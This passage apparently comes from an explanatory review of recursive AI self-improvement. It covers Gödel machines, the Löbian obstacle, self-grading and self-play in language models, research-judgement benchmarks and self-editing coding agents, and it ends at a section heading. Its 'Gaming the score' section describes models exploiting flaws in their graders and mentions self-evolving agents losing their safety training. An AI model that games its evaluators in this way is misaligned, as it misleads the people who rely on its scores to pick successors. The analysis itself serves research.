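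With 1,024 boxes, the searcher has 0 bits at the start, 5.5 after opening half of the boxes, and all 10 by the end. The contents of the boxes never change, but more work makes more of the information usable. Zenil and colleagues doubt that language models can improve themselves without limit just by training on their own output, yet they still call the information bound "the floor of the discussion, not its conclusion".

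The bound also applies only to closed systems, whereas real AI systems read new data and run experiments. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) avoids the logarithmic limit by assuming that each extension of a system adds a minimum amount of novelty that no fixed program could compute from the system's history. Experiments could supply this novelty, but a list of coin flips could too, so the assumption does not ensure that the system improves.

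### The Gödel machine

Eurisko had no reliable way to tell whether an edit would help. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who showed how a formal system can contain statements about itself.

The machine starts with two programs, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. It also has a set of axioms, the statements from which its proofs begin. They describe its hardware, its own initial code, whatever it knows about its environment, and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher generates possible replacements for the machine's software, together with attempts to prove this statement about one of them:

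utility of switching to the replacement now > utility of carrying on as before

Once the machine has a proof, it runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher. If it didn't switch, it would keep searching, so the expected utility of not switching already accounts for any better replacement it might find later. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal", provided the axioms are consistent. Some proofs could be easy. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes almost no time to carry out, the machine may be able to prove that switching is better without calculating the exact utility of either choice.

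The second step of the argument, that the changes a system keeps are improvements, holds in this design as long as the axioms are true. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's theorems imply that some true statements will have no proof in its system, but running out of time is the more practical problem. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and a program's share shrinks exponentially with its length. If the language has ten instructions, a program of 100 instructions gets about one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the time.

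Schmidhuber recognises that slow search is a problem. He says that earlier methods with fixed searchers are typically slowed by far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, and that a Gödel machine could escape this by rewriting its searcher. But the original, slow searcher has to find the first proof, and it may not do so within the machine's lifetime, in which case the machine's optimality is of little use. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, observe that practical self-improving systems, including language-model agents that edit their own code, now rely on tests or statistical estimates instead of proof.

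### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that requires proof before it acts runs into another problem when its successor will also act on proofs. In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described an agent that acts only when it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. The agent's goal is to build a more intelligent successor that will follow the same rule. Because it cannot predict everything a more intelligent agent will do, it cannot check the successor's actions one by one. It needs a general argument: the successor will do only what T proves to be safe, and whatever T proves is true, so whatever the successor does will be safe.

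The agent cannot prove the middle premise. The logician Martin Löb proved that if T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true", then T can prove S itself. So if T could prove this premise for every statement S, it could prove every statement, including false ones, which a consistent T cannot do.

An agent that reasons in one formal system can trust the proofs of a weaker one. Let T₀ be a formal system, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that reasons in T₉₉, which can approve one that reasons in T₉₈. After a hundred generations the line reaches T₀ and can go no further by this method. The later agents might still be faster and better at most tasks, since "weaker" here refers only to what a system can prove.

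Later work mostly gives up the demand for certainty. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be right to within any margin, though not exactly. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them and revises those probabilities as it calculates. The algorithm eventually comes to rely on its later probabilities. If it assumes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90 per cent, it gives the statement a probability of about 90 per cent or more now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm never has to prove that its later probabilities are right. However, the result concerns beliefs, not when an agent should rewrite its code, and the algorithm is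 far too slow to use.

Despite the obstacle, systems can still improve without proof. People trust their own future reasoning without proving it sound, and AI companies approve new models based on tests. But the obstacle limits how sure anyone can be that a long series of self-modifications will stay safe.

### A threshold for introspection

Zhang and colleagues propose that a system must be able to examine itself before it can keep improving without help. They start from the computing pioneer John von Neumann's observation in the 1940s that machines usually make things simpler than themselves, while living things can have descendants more complex than they are. Von Neumann suggested that machines above a critical size could do this too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the corresponding threshold for recursive self-improvement is introspection, meaning a program's ability to simulate its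 own operation.

Their construction relies on a theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. The program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, an evaluator scores the result, and a modifier writes a new version that does the same. If the evaluator checks proofs and the modifier searches for them, the program becomes a Gödel machine. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that only systems built in this way can sustain recursive self-modification. They prove three related theorems:

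- A program of this kind can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of rewrites.
- A system that can deliberately rewrite every part of itself must contain a full description of itself and something that can read it, provided nobody supplies its code from outside.
- No procedure can decide, for every possible successor, whether it meets a given standard of performance.

Zhang and colleagues review existing experiments on introspection in current language models, but add no new data. Some of the results conflict. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, while Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models and found no such privileged access. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", and suggest that this helps explain why the models' attempts at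 self-improvement level off.

The theorems give the conjecture less support than they seem to. The proof of the first uses an evaluator that accepts every change and a modifier that tries all possible strings of code until it reaches the right one, so it shows that the program can become anything, including something much worse. The second theorem concerns a system's ability to rewrite every part of itself, but a system might improve a great deal by changing only some parts. The theorem also assumes that nobody gives the system its own code, whereas an AI company has complete copies of its models' weights and training programs and could give a model access to them. Zhang and colleagues correctly reply that such a system would not be fully autonomous, but a company and its models could still produce an intelligence explosion together.

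The evidence from language models is weak too. Zhang and colleagues spend only one sentence of their review on whether models use self-knowledge to improve themselves, the ability closest to their conjecture. They cite no experiment that gave a system more self-knowledge and measured whether its improvement lasted longer. They say progress might also level off because models trained on other models' output can lose variety, which would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

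The third theorem is better supported, since it follows from Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science. But it rules out only a test that works for every possible program. Developers need one that works for the few successors they are considering, and they can accept some mistakes.

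## Evaluation: telling an improvement from a change

How accurate an evaluator must be depends on what share of the proposed changes are good. Suppose a system proposes 100 changes, of which 10 would each help by one unit and 90 would each do one unit of harm. An evaluator that accepts 90 per cent of the good changes and rejects 90 per cent of the bad ones would still accept nine of each on average, so the system would gain nothing. If it accepted only 5 per cent of the bad changes, the system would gain 4.5 units on average, and if it accepted 20 per cent, the system would lose 9.

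In general, if a fraction p of the proposals are good, and the evaluator accepts a fraction a of the good ones and a fraction b of the bad ones, the average result per proposal is

p × a × (size of a gain) − (1 − p) × b × (size of a loss)

Bad proposals outnumber good ones nine to one in the example, so keeping bad changes out matters much more than letting every good one in. Accepting all ten good changes instead of nine would add one unit, while cutting the false acceptance rate from 10 to 5 per cent would add 4.5.

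An evaluator that works in early rounds can fail in later ones, because good proposals may become rarer once a system has made the obvious improvements. If only five of the next 100 proposals would help, an evaluator that accepts 90 per cent of good changes and 5 per cent of bad ones keeps, on average, 4.5 good changes and 4.75 bad ones. The system then slowly gets worse, even though its evaluator is as accurate as before. A stronger system might instead propose a higher share of good changes, in which case a less accurate evaluator would be enough.

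A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose 10 good changes and 90 bad ones must pass two tests, each of which accepts 90 per cent of good changes and 10 per cent of bad ones. If the tests' errors are independent, an average of 8.1 good changes and 0.9 bad ones get through, for a net gain of 7.2. If both tests wrongly accept the same bad changes, the second adds nothing. Such shared errors are a particular worry when a model judges its own work, because whatever led it to make a mistake may also lead it to approve the mistake.

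### Checking an answer and producing one

The main reason to think a system could evaluate its own work is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Solving a sudoku can take an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a minute. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a measurable quantity called the generation-verification gap.

Let J(f) be the average true score of model f's answers on some task. A second model g, which may be the same model, grades each answer, and û_g stands for its grades. A rule w converts each grade into a weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers that g accepts and 0 for the rest. Then f[w(û_g)] stands for f's answers after this weighting, and the gap is

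gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 40 are right. If the grader accepts 80 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, it keeps 32 right and 18 wrong. Of the accepted answers, 64 per cent are right, so the gap between them and the original answers is 24 points. If the grader accepted 80 per cent of both kinds, the share would stay at 40 per cent and the gap would be zero. The model then trains on the accepted answers. If training fails to pass on ε of the gap, the new model improves by at least the gap minus ε.

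Song and colleagues measured the gap in open models of various sizes from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, mostly on mathematics problems. They drew 128 answers to each question and asked a model to grade every one. The smallest models gained nothing by grading themselves. Among larger models, the gap relative to the room left for improvement grew with training compute, though only with some grading prompts. This supports the expectation that self-evaluation works better as models grow.

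On some tasks, models gained almost nothing from grading their own answers. Qwen-2 72B, the largest model in its family, answered 41 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly, and self-grading changed that by less than one point. A model that has never learned a fact is unlikely to recognise it. Qwen-2 72B solved 9 per cent of small sudoku puzzles, and self-grading added 17 points, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing. A sudoku is easier to check than to solve, but a model must still be able to check it.

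Song and colleagues found that stronger graders widened the gap when the answering model stayed the same, while stronger answering models narrowed it when the grader stayed the same, because their mistakes were harder to spot. A fixed grader will therefore become less useful as the models it grades improve, so in a recursive process the grader has to improve too.

Song and colleagues put four Qwen-1.5 models, with between 7 and 72 billion weights, through several rounds of answering, grading and retraining on school mathematics. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for all four sizes. The 7-billion model became more likely to solve a problem within a few tries, but less likely to solve it within a large number of tries, because it lost some problems that it had solved only occasionally. Song and colleagues suspect that the model could not recognise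 answers that were right but rare, so it trained itself out of giving them.

### AlphaZero

Self-improvement can go much further when the evaluator makes no mistakes. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind reported that AlphaZero started with random moves, knowing only the rules of chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). They reported that within 24 hours it played each game at a superhuman level and defeated a champion program.

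AlphaZero's neural network takes a position, suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search then explores many possible continuations and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion. The program plays whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network so that it suggests the moves the search selected and predicts the games' actual results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

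The search gives AlphaZero something like a generation-verification gap, since looking ahead improves on the network's quick guess. If the network and the search both overrate a kind of position, the program loses games from it, and those losses correct the estimate. The opponent improves at the same pace as the program, so the games never become too easy.

Few activities come with fixed rules, a perfect simulation and an exact result within minutes. Mathematics is one of the closest, because a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, point to AI's solutions of "extremely complex unsolved math problems" as the most notable sign of its progress. But a proof checker doesn't show which theorems are worth proving. Coding agents that edit their own scaffolds rely on tests, which cover only the cases someone thought to include.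 AlphaZero never changed its own training method, so its rise is evidence that good evaluation can improve a system greatly, not that the system got better at improving itself.

### Language models reviewing their own answers

Language models have often done badly with nothing but their own judgement to go on. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to stop the process as soon as the model was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The percentages of correct answers were:

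| Model | Test | First answer | After two unaided rounds | With the correct answers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4 | School mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| Llama-2 | School mathematics | 62.0 | 36.5 | not tested |

The last column makes the models look better at correcting themselves than they are. Revision stops once an answer is right, so the score cannot fall. Guessing could also account for much of the gain on the common-sense test, whose questions have five options. A model that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would fix a quarter of its mistakes in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, or half in all. That would raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8 to 87.9 per cent. The mathematics problems have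 no list of options, so the rise from 75.9 to 84.3 per cent is better evidence that a model can correct a mistake when given a signal that its answer is wrong.

Without that information, the models often could not tell whether their answers were right. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three-quarters of the mathematics problems, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Rewording the request to review did not help. Some of the declines were small. All the models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4-Turbo's fall from 91.5 to 90 per cent in mathematics amounts to three questions. Llama-2's fall is far too large to be due to chance.

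Having several copies of a model criticise one another did not replace an outside check. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, giving nine answers in all, solved 83.0 per cent of the mathematics problems. Taking the most common of nine independent answers solved 88.2 per cent. Voting works here because the most common answer is usually right, but it fails on any question where that answer is wrong.

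The models in these experiments are several generations old, but later researchers still describe the problem. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a finding by Li (2026) that weaker models fix a higher proportion of their own errors than stronger ones. The errors that remain in a strong model are harder to fix, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that a better model's mistakes are more difficult to detect.

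Training can make self-correction more reliable. *AhaPro* (2026) describes unaided self-correction as unreliable, but also cites SCoRe, a method that uses reinforcement learning over several attempts to teach a model to correct itself. A model trained this way needs no outside feedback when it corrects an answer, because it received the feedback during training. The important uncertainty is how well the skill carries over to problems unlike those in its training, especially in research, where the problems are supposed to be new.

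### Training on self-made data

When models train on text generated by other models, losses can build up from one generation to the next. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of language models, each on text from the one before, and found that the later models degraded, an effect they called model collapse.

Rare things disappear first when models learn from other models' output. Suppose a word makes up 1 per cent of all text, and each model learns from a sample of 100 words. The sample has a 37 per cent chance of not containing the word. A model that has never seen the word will not write it, and neither will any successor that learns only from that model's output. Real training samples are vastly larger, but some of the things in them are also far rarer than this word.

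Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that collapse depends on discarding the original data. In their experiments, models did not collapse when each round added its text to the existing data, including the real data, instead of replacing it. A simplified mathematical model shows why. If every generation trains only on the latest data, the sampling error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If every generation trains on all the data so far, the contributions to the error shrink like 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, so the total stays below 1.65 times the first contribution.

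This reply answers the prediction that training on AI-written text must ruin future models, since AI companies can keep their human-written data. It does not show that such training improves them. To improve, a model needs a way to pick out text that is better than its average output. Safety can degrade as well as capability. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a study in which an isolated society of self-evolving agents gradually lost its safety training.

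### Models that grade themselves and set their own exercises

Newer methods add the missing selection, and several let models produce both the exercises and the grades. In self-rewarding training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model writes several answers to a request, grades them, and is trained to prefer the answers it graded highest. They reported that over three rounds, Llama 2 got better at both following instructions and grading. Song and colleagues regard those results as consistent with their own limit of two or three rounds. They also caution that fine-tuning can raise a score by changing the length or format of answers without improving reasoning. In their own experiment, the first round raised two models' accuracy by more than the gap could explain, because the models had learned to put answers in the required format.

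Other systems also invent the problems. A proposer, usually a copy of the same model, writes tasks for a solver and is rewarded when they are neither too easy nor too hard. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) compares several of these systems. Absolute Zero poses programming tasks and checks the answers by running code. R-Zero has no such check, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The paper concludes that such methods improve quickly at first, then become unstable or collapse within a few rounds as the proposer increasingly writes trivial or impossible tasks.

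Voting can reinforce a solver's mistakes. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, training will make it more common, and the next vote will be more lopsided. An impossible question can also look like a good exercise, because it splits the solver's answers as a suitably hard question would.

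*Dr. Zero* (2026) applied the approach to agents that answer questions by searching for information, and reports large gains in the first round. In the second round, the model with 3 billion weights improved by a further 2.2 per cent, while the model with 7 billion fell from 0.372 to 0.360 on the performance measure. Further rounds produced little or no improvement in either model.

Running code is a far better check on answers than a vote, but it does not show whether the tasks are useful. According to a study cited in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), self-play normally collapses without both control over which data enter the training set and a reward that stays tied to reality. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* adds that once the exercises contain nothing the model can still learn, further training amounts to the model copying itself.

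The best result so far comes from *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), a system that also trains its judge. A challenger writes tasks, a solver answers them and the judge grades the answers. The judge learns from pairs of answers that the designers ranked in advance according to how the system produced them, rather than from its own grades. An answer from the solver ranks above one from the challenger, and an answer the solver built by splitting the task into parts ranks above one it wrote in a single attempt. J-Zero kept improving through at least ten rounds, while the comparison systems got worse after two. It beat them by an average of 4.2 points on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points on tasks without.

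J-Zero shows that the limit of two or three rounds comes from particular designs, not from self-training in general. But its judge's training pairs assume that splitting a task into parts produces better answers. That is probably true on average, but where it isn't, the judge learns the wrong preference. Ten rounds of gains also do not show that an eleventh or a hundredth would help.

### Gaming the score

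Training against a flawed evaluator selects for answers that the evaluator scores too highly. Suppose a grader scores honest answers at most 9 out of 10, but one answer in a hundred happens to contain a phrase that always earns a 10. If the system picks the better of two answers, the chance that at least one contains the phrase is about 2 per cent. If it picks the best of 100, the chance is 63 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. The same grader that was adequate for choosing between two answers becomes useless when the system searches through many. If the system then trains on the winning answers, it learns to use the phrase regularly.

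A model can exploit its grader's errors without anyone intending it and without having any notion of cheating. Song and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they ran knockout tournaments in which a model compared answers two at a time. Accuracy usually improved less with each round, because an answer that survives many comparisons is more likely to have benefited from the grader's errors. When the models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, they gave 10 most often. In systems that write their own exercises, the proposer can also exploit its reward, and *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites work that attributes the plateau in long runs to this.

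Leading models show signs of the same habit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may differ from what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it matches what one would expect from a model trained extensively against AI graders.

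Gaming is especially serious in a recursive process because the score determines which system carries out the next round. A company that picks the wrong successor because of an inflated benchmark score may then ask that successor to write the next benchmark, so the error can affect later rounds. More capability does not automatically fix this, since it helps a system find flaws in its evaluator as well as build a better one.

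### Judging research without an exact test

Much AI research has no equivalent of a game's result. Someone has to decide which ideas deserve an experiment before knowing how it will turn out. In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested this kind of judgement by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals to answer 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion, the figure was 68 per cent for preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only confident preferences with a difference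 of at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

They estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41 per cent, which is statistically no different from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so most of the ranking among models means little. The human estimate is also uncertain. A more common method gives 83 per cent, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

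Some of the failures look correctable. Reversing the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models did 17 points better on those pairs. Fable 5's overall score also rose from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason.

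For these reasons, Baig and colleagues thought that future models could close the gap, but general ability alone did not close it among the models they tested. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that a model can be very good at carrying out tasks without being good at this kind of judgement.

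It is less clear how well TASTE measures a model's ability to recognise good research. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record which ones researchers preferred, not which would have worked. A model with better judgement than the researchers would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that each researcher spent about ten minutes on a proposal, and argued that neither the people nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

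Models do far better when experiments return a score. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave them eight research problems from AI development. The model designed one experiment after another, and a separate coding agent ran each one and reported the results. Sherburn measured skill by compute, so a model that reached an expert's score with half the expert's computation counted as twice as good. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as good as the best human attempt, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The whole interval is above 1, so the model's lead is fairly secure, but the size of that lead is uncertain.

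In August 2026 Anthropic reported a similar result for safety research with measurable goals. AI agents developed methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models, and their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for and in conversations designed to draw out the misbehaviour, so the agents had not simply learned to game the original tests.

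Choosing what to work on remains harder for models than working on it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models anticipated the broad directions but did much worse on the specific approaches. The test gives no credit for a good idea that nobody published, so it also penalises originality. Hall and Myers found a similar split in political science, where the newest models designed better studies than those a leading scholar had published but mostly failed to pick better questions.

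An AI company can partly make up for poor judgement about ideas by running more experiments and keeping whatever works, since results are a more reliable test. But each experiment uses compute and time, so poor judgement still slows progress. And Baig and colleagues point out that some questions, such as how a future, more capable system will behave, have no ground truth yet to check a forecast against.

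## Improving the improver: whether gains carry over to the next round

The third step of the argument is that a system's changes to itself make it better at making further improvements. Higher scores alone do not show this, so an experiment has to measure that ability separately.

### What counts as a recursive gain

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, proposes a test for a single round. The system must have helped to produce its successor, so that changing some part of the system would have changed how the successor came about. The successor must also be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Let w(r, q) be the least work that system r needs to build something better than itself by an amount q. A round from system rₜ to its successor rₜ₊₁ then shows "positive recursive gain" if

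w(rₜ₊₁, q) < w(rₜ, q)

Sunehag calls a process recursive self-improvement only if such gains continue along a chain of systems, each of which helps produce the next.

An agent's skill as an improver should be judged by how much it can improve on its own score. Suppose one agent solves 40 per cent of a set of problems and needs 100 hours of computing to build an agent that solves 60 per cent. Its successor solves 55 per cent and needs only 50 hours to build one that solves 60 per cent. The successor is the less efficient improver, because it needs 10 hours for each percentage point gained, compared with 5 for the first agent. It reaches 60 per cent sooner only because it starts much closer.

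The successor in this example might still be the better improver, needing more hours per point only because its predecessor had already made the easy improvements. Sunehag's test therefore checks the third step of the argument together with the fourth, which is that later gains do not shrink too fast. To separate them, an experimenter can give both agents the same job, such as improving the same piece of software, and see which does it better.

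The result can also depend on whether one counts human work or machine work. A new model might cut the researchers' share of a round from 100 hours to 20 but use four times as much computation. The round will be shorter if the researchers' work was the bottleneck. Sunehag counts human and machine work separately for this reason.

### Agents that edit their own code

In 2023 Eric Zelikman and colleagues tested improver ability directly with the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). They started with a short program, the improver, that prompts a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code and judged each new improver by the programs it produced for another task. The language model and the scoring stayed fixed. Over successive rounds, the improvers got better on average with GPT-4 but worse with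 the weaker GPT-3.5. This kind of loop can produce a better improver, but apparently only if the model writing the changes is good enough.

Later experiments used complete coding agents and two standard tests. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and an agent has to fix each one by changing the project's code. Polyglot contains programming exercises in several languages. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the 2025 Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) as the first coding agent to edit its own entire codebase. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17 to 53 per cent on a random selection of SWE-bench problems.

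*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had more informative controls. Its system, the DGM, replaced the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. The DGM began with a simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, it picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, read a record of that agent's failures and suggested a change, which the agent then wrote into its own code. The new version joined the archive if it could still edit code.

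The agent could rewrite its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps. It could not change the language model it ran on, which was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench experiment. The tests, the rule for picking agents and the instructions to o1 also stayed fixed. Useful changes included letting the agent replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and making it retry if its answer altered only test files. A SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

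Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions of the DGM with one feature removed. The percentages of problems solved were:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best-scoring agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Always builds on the latest agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

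On the full Polyglot set, the DGM's best agent solved 30.7 per cent of the problems, up from 14.2.

The version in which the starting agent writes every change tests the third step, because its improver never gets better. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full DGM, so most of the progress did not require a better improver. Letting the improved agents do the editing added the other 11 and 10 points. It also made the edits more reliable. In the full DGM, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with about a third when the starting agent wrote every change.

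This is real evidence that the improver got better, but the full DGM also cost more to run. The version with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 and gained 1.9 points per $1,000, while the full DGM gained 1.4. The fixed version's gains had tapered off early, so a larger budget might have added little, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not report running it with the full DGM's budget. Luck is a less likely explanation, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full DGM averaged 40.7 per cent and varied little.

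### The best agent may have poor descendants

The best coder may not always be the best improver. The DGM did ten points worse on SWE-bench when it always built on the agent with the highest score. The line that led to its best agent also included two versions that scored lower than their parents.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well an agent's score predicts the quality of its descendants. After a search had finished, they compared the score that the search had used to choose each agent with the best score among that agent's descendants. For SICA and the DGM, the correlations were between 0.27 and 0.44, depending on the test and the method of calculation, so a linear prediction from an agent's score would account for only about 8 to 20 per cent of the variation in its best descendant's score.

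This relation is surprisingly weak, since each child starts as a copy of its parent with one change and should inherit most of what made the parent good. One explanation is that some changes raise an agent's score without helping it to edit itself. For example, making three attempts at every problem and submitting the best one would raise an agent's score at once, but might not improve its ideas for redesigning itself. By contrast, a more reliable editing tool might add little to the score now but make every later change more likely to work.

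Wang and colleagues built the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) to take account of this. It judges an agent by its whole family:

family score = problems solved by the agent and all its descendants ÷ problems they attempted

Suppose agent A solves 6 problems out of 10 and its two children solve 4 and 5. Agent B solves 5 out of 10 and its children solve 6 and 7. A's own score is higher, but its family score is 15 out of 30, while B's is 18. The HGM would be more likely to build on B. It picks partly at random so that a few unlucky results don't rule out a family.

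The family score predicted the best descendant much better, with correlations of 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot when agents with more test results were given more weight. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant from these calculations to avoid circularity. The correlations still do not measure improver ability alone, because a family that gets more attempts has more chances of producing one excellent member, and an agent's own score is unreliable when it is based on only a few problems.

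In a direct comparison, SICA, the DGM and the HGM all started from the same agent, and each had 800 attempts at test problems. The language models stayed fixed. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 wrote the changes and the smaller GPT-5-mini attempted the problems.

| Method | SWE-bench problems solved, out of 60 | Polyglot, per cent solved | Processor-hours on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 24 | 20.3 | |
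| SICA | 30 | 25.4 | 572 |
| DGM | 32 | 27.1 | 2,385 |
| HGM | 34 | 30.5 | 347 |

The HGM solved only two more SWE-bench problems than the DGM, which could easily be luck. The saving in time is clearer, at 517 processor-hours against the DGM's 1,231, although part of it comes from running many tests and edits in parallel. On the same benchmark, SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 attempts and stopped changing itself.

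Wang and colleagues then ran the HGM on all 500 SWE-bench problems, starting from a stronger agent and allowing 8,000 attempts. The share of problems solved rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. Some of the improvement carried over to problems from a related test that the search had never used, where the final agent solved 40.1 per cent and the starting agent 34.8 per cent. SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent, solved 39.6 per cent of these unseen problems with the same language model.

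### Letting the improver change itself

Gains are more likely to carry over in coding agents, because changing one's own code is itself a programming task. An agent for writing poetry could write better poems without getting better at editing its own program. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, use this example to explain why the DGM's approach may not extend beyond coding. They also regard the DGM's fixed method of suggesting changes as a bottleneck.

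Their system is a single program that can edit all of itself, with one part that does the task and another that makes changes. The language models and the tests stay fixed, as does the rule for picking versions in the main experiments. On Polyglot, the system gained about as much as the DGM. It also improved at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots. Earlier self-improving systems struggled on these tasks unless people customised the systems.

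Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then came close to testing improver ability on its own. They took programs that had developed on paper review and robotics and had them produce agents for a new job, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The programs were still effective, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes changes rather than the part that does the task. While working on the earlier jobs, the programs had added a lasting memory and a way of tracking how each version performed, both of which would help with improving almost anything.

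This is better evidence for the third step than a rising score on coding problems, because the improver did better at a job it had not practised. But it does not show that an improver can keep getting better. A system gains a lot from its first lasting memory, and probably less from later refinements. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues write that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

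Other systems from 2026 change how the search checks or selects agents. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes how the Red Queen Gödel Machine develops a reviewer alongside the coding agent, which assesses each task before the full test. AIDE² keeps a rewrite of itself only after an evaluation it cannot see, which makes the score harder to game. The system in *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reached 78.3 per cent on the 60 SWE-bench problems and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. The HGM had reached 56.7 per cent on the same 60 problems. But the newer system ran on Qwen3.6, a model from April 2026, so its higher score may be due more to the model than to the search.

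### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

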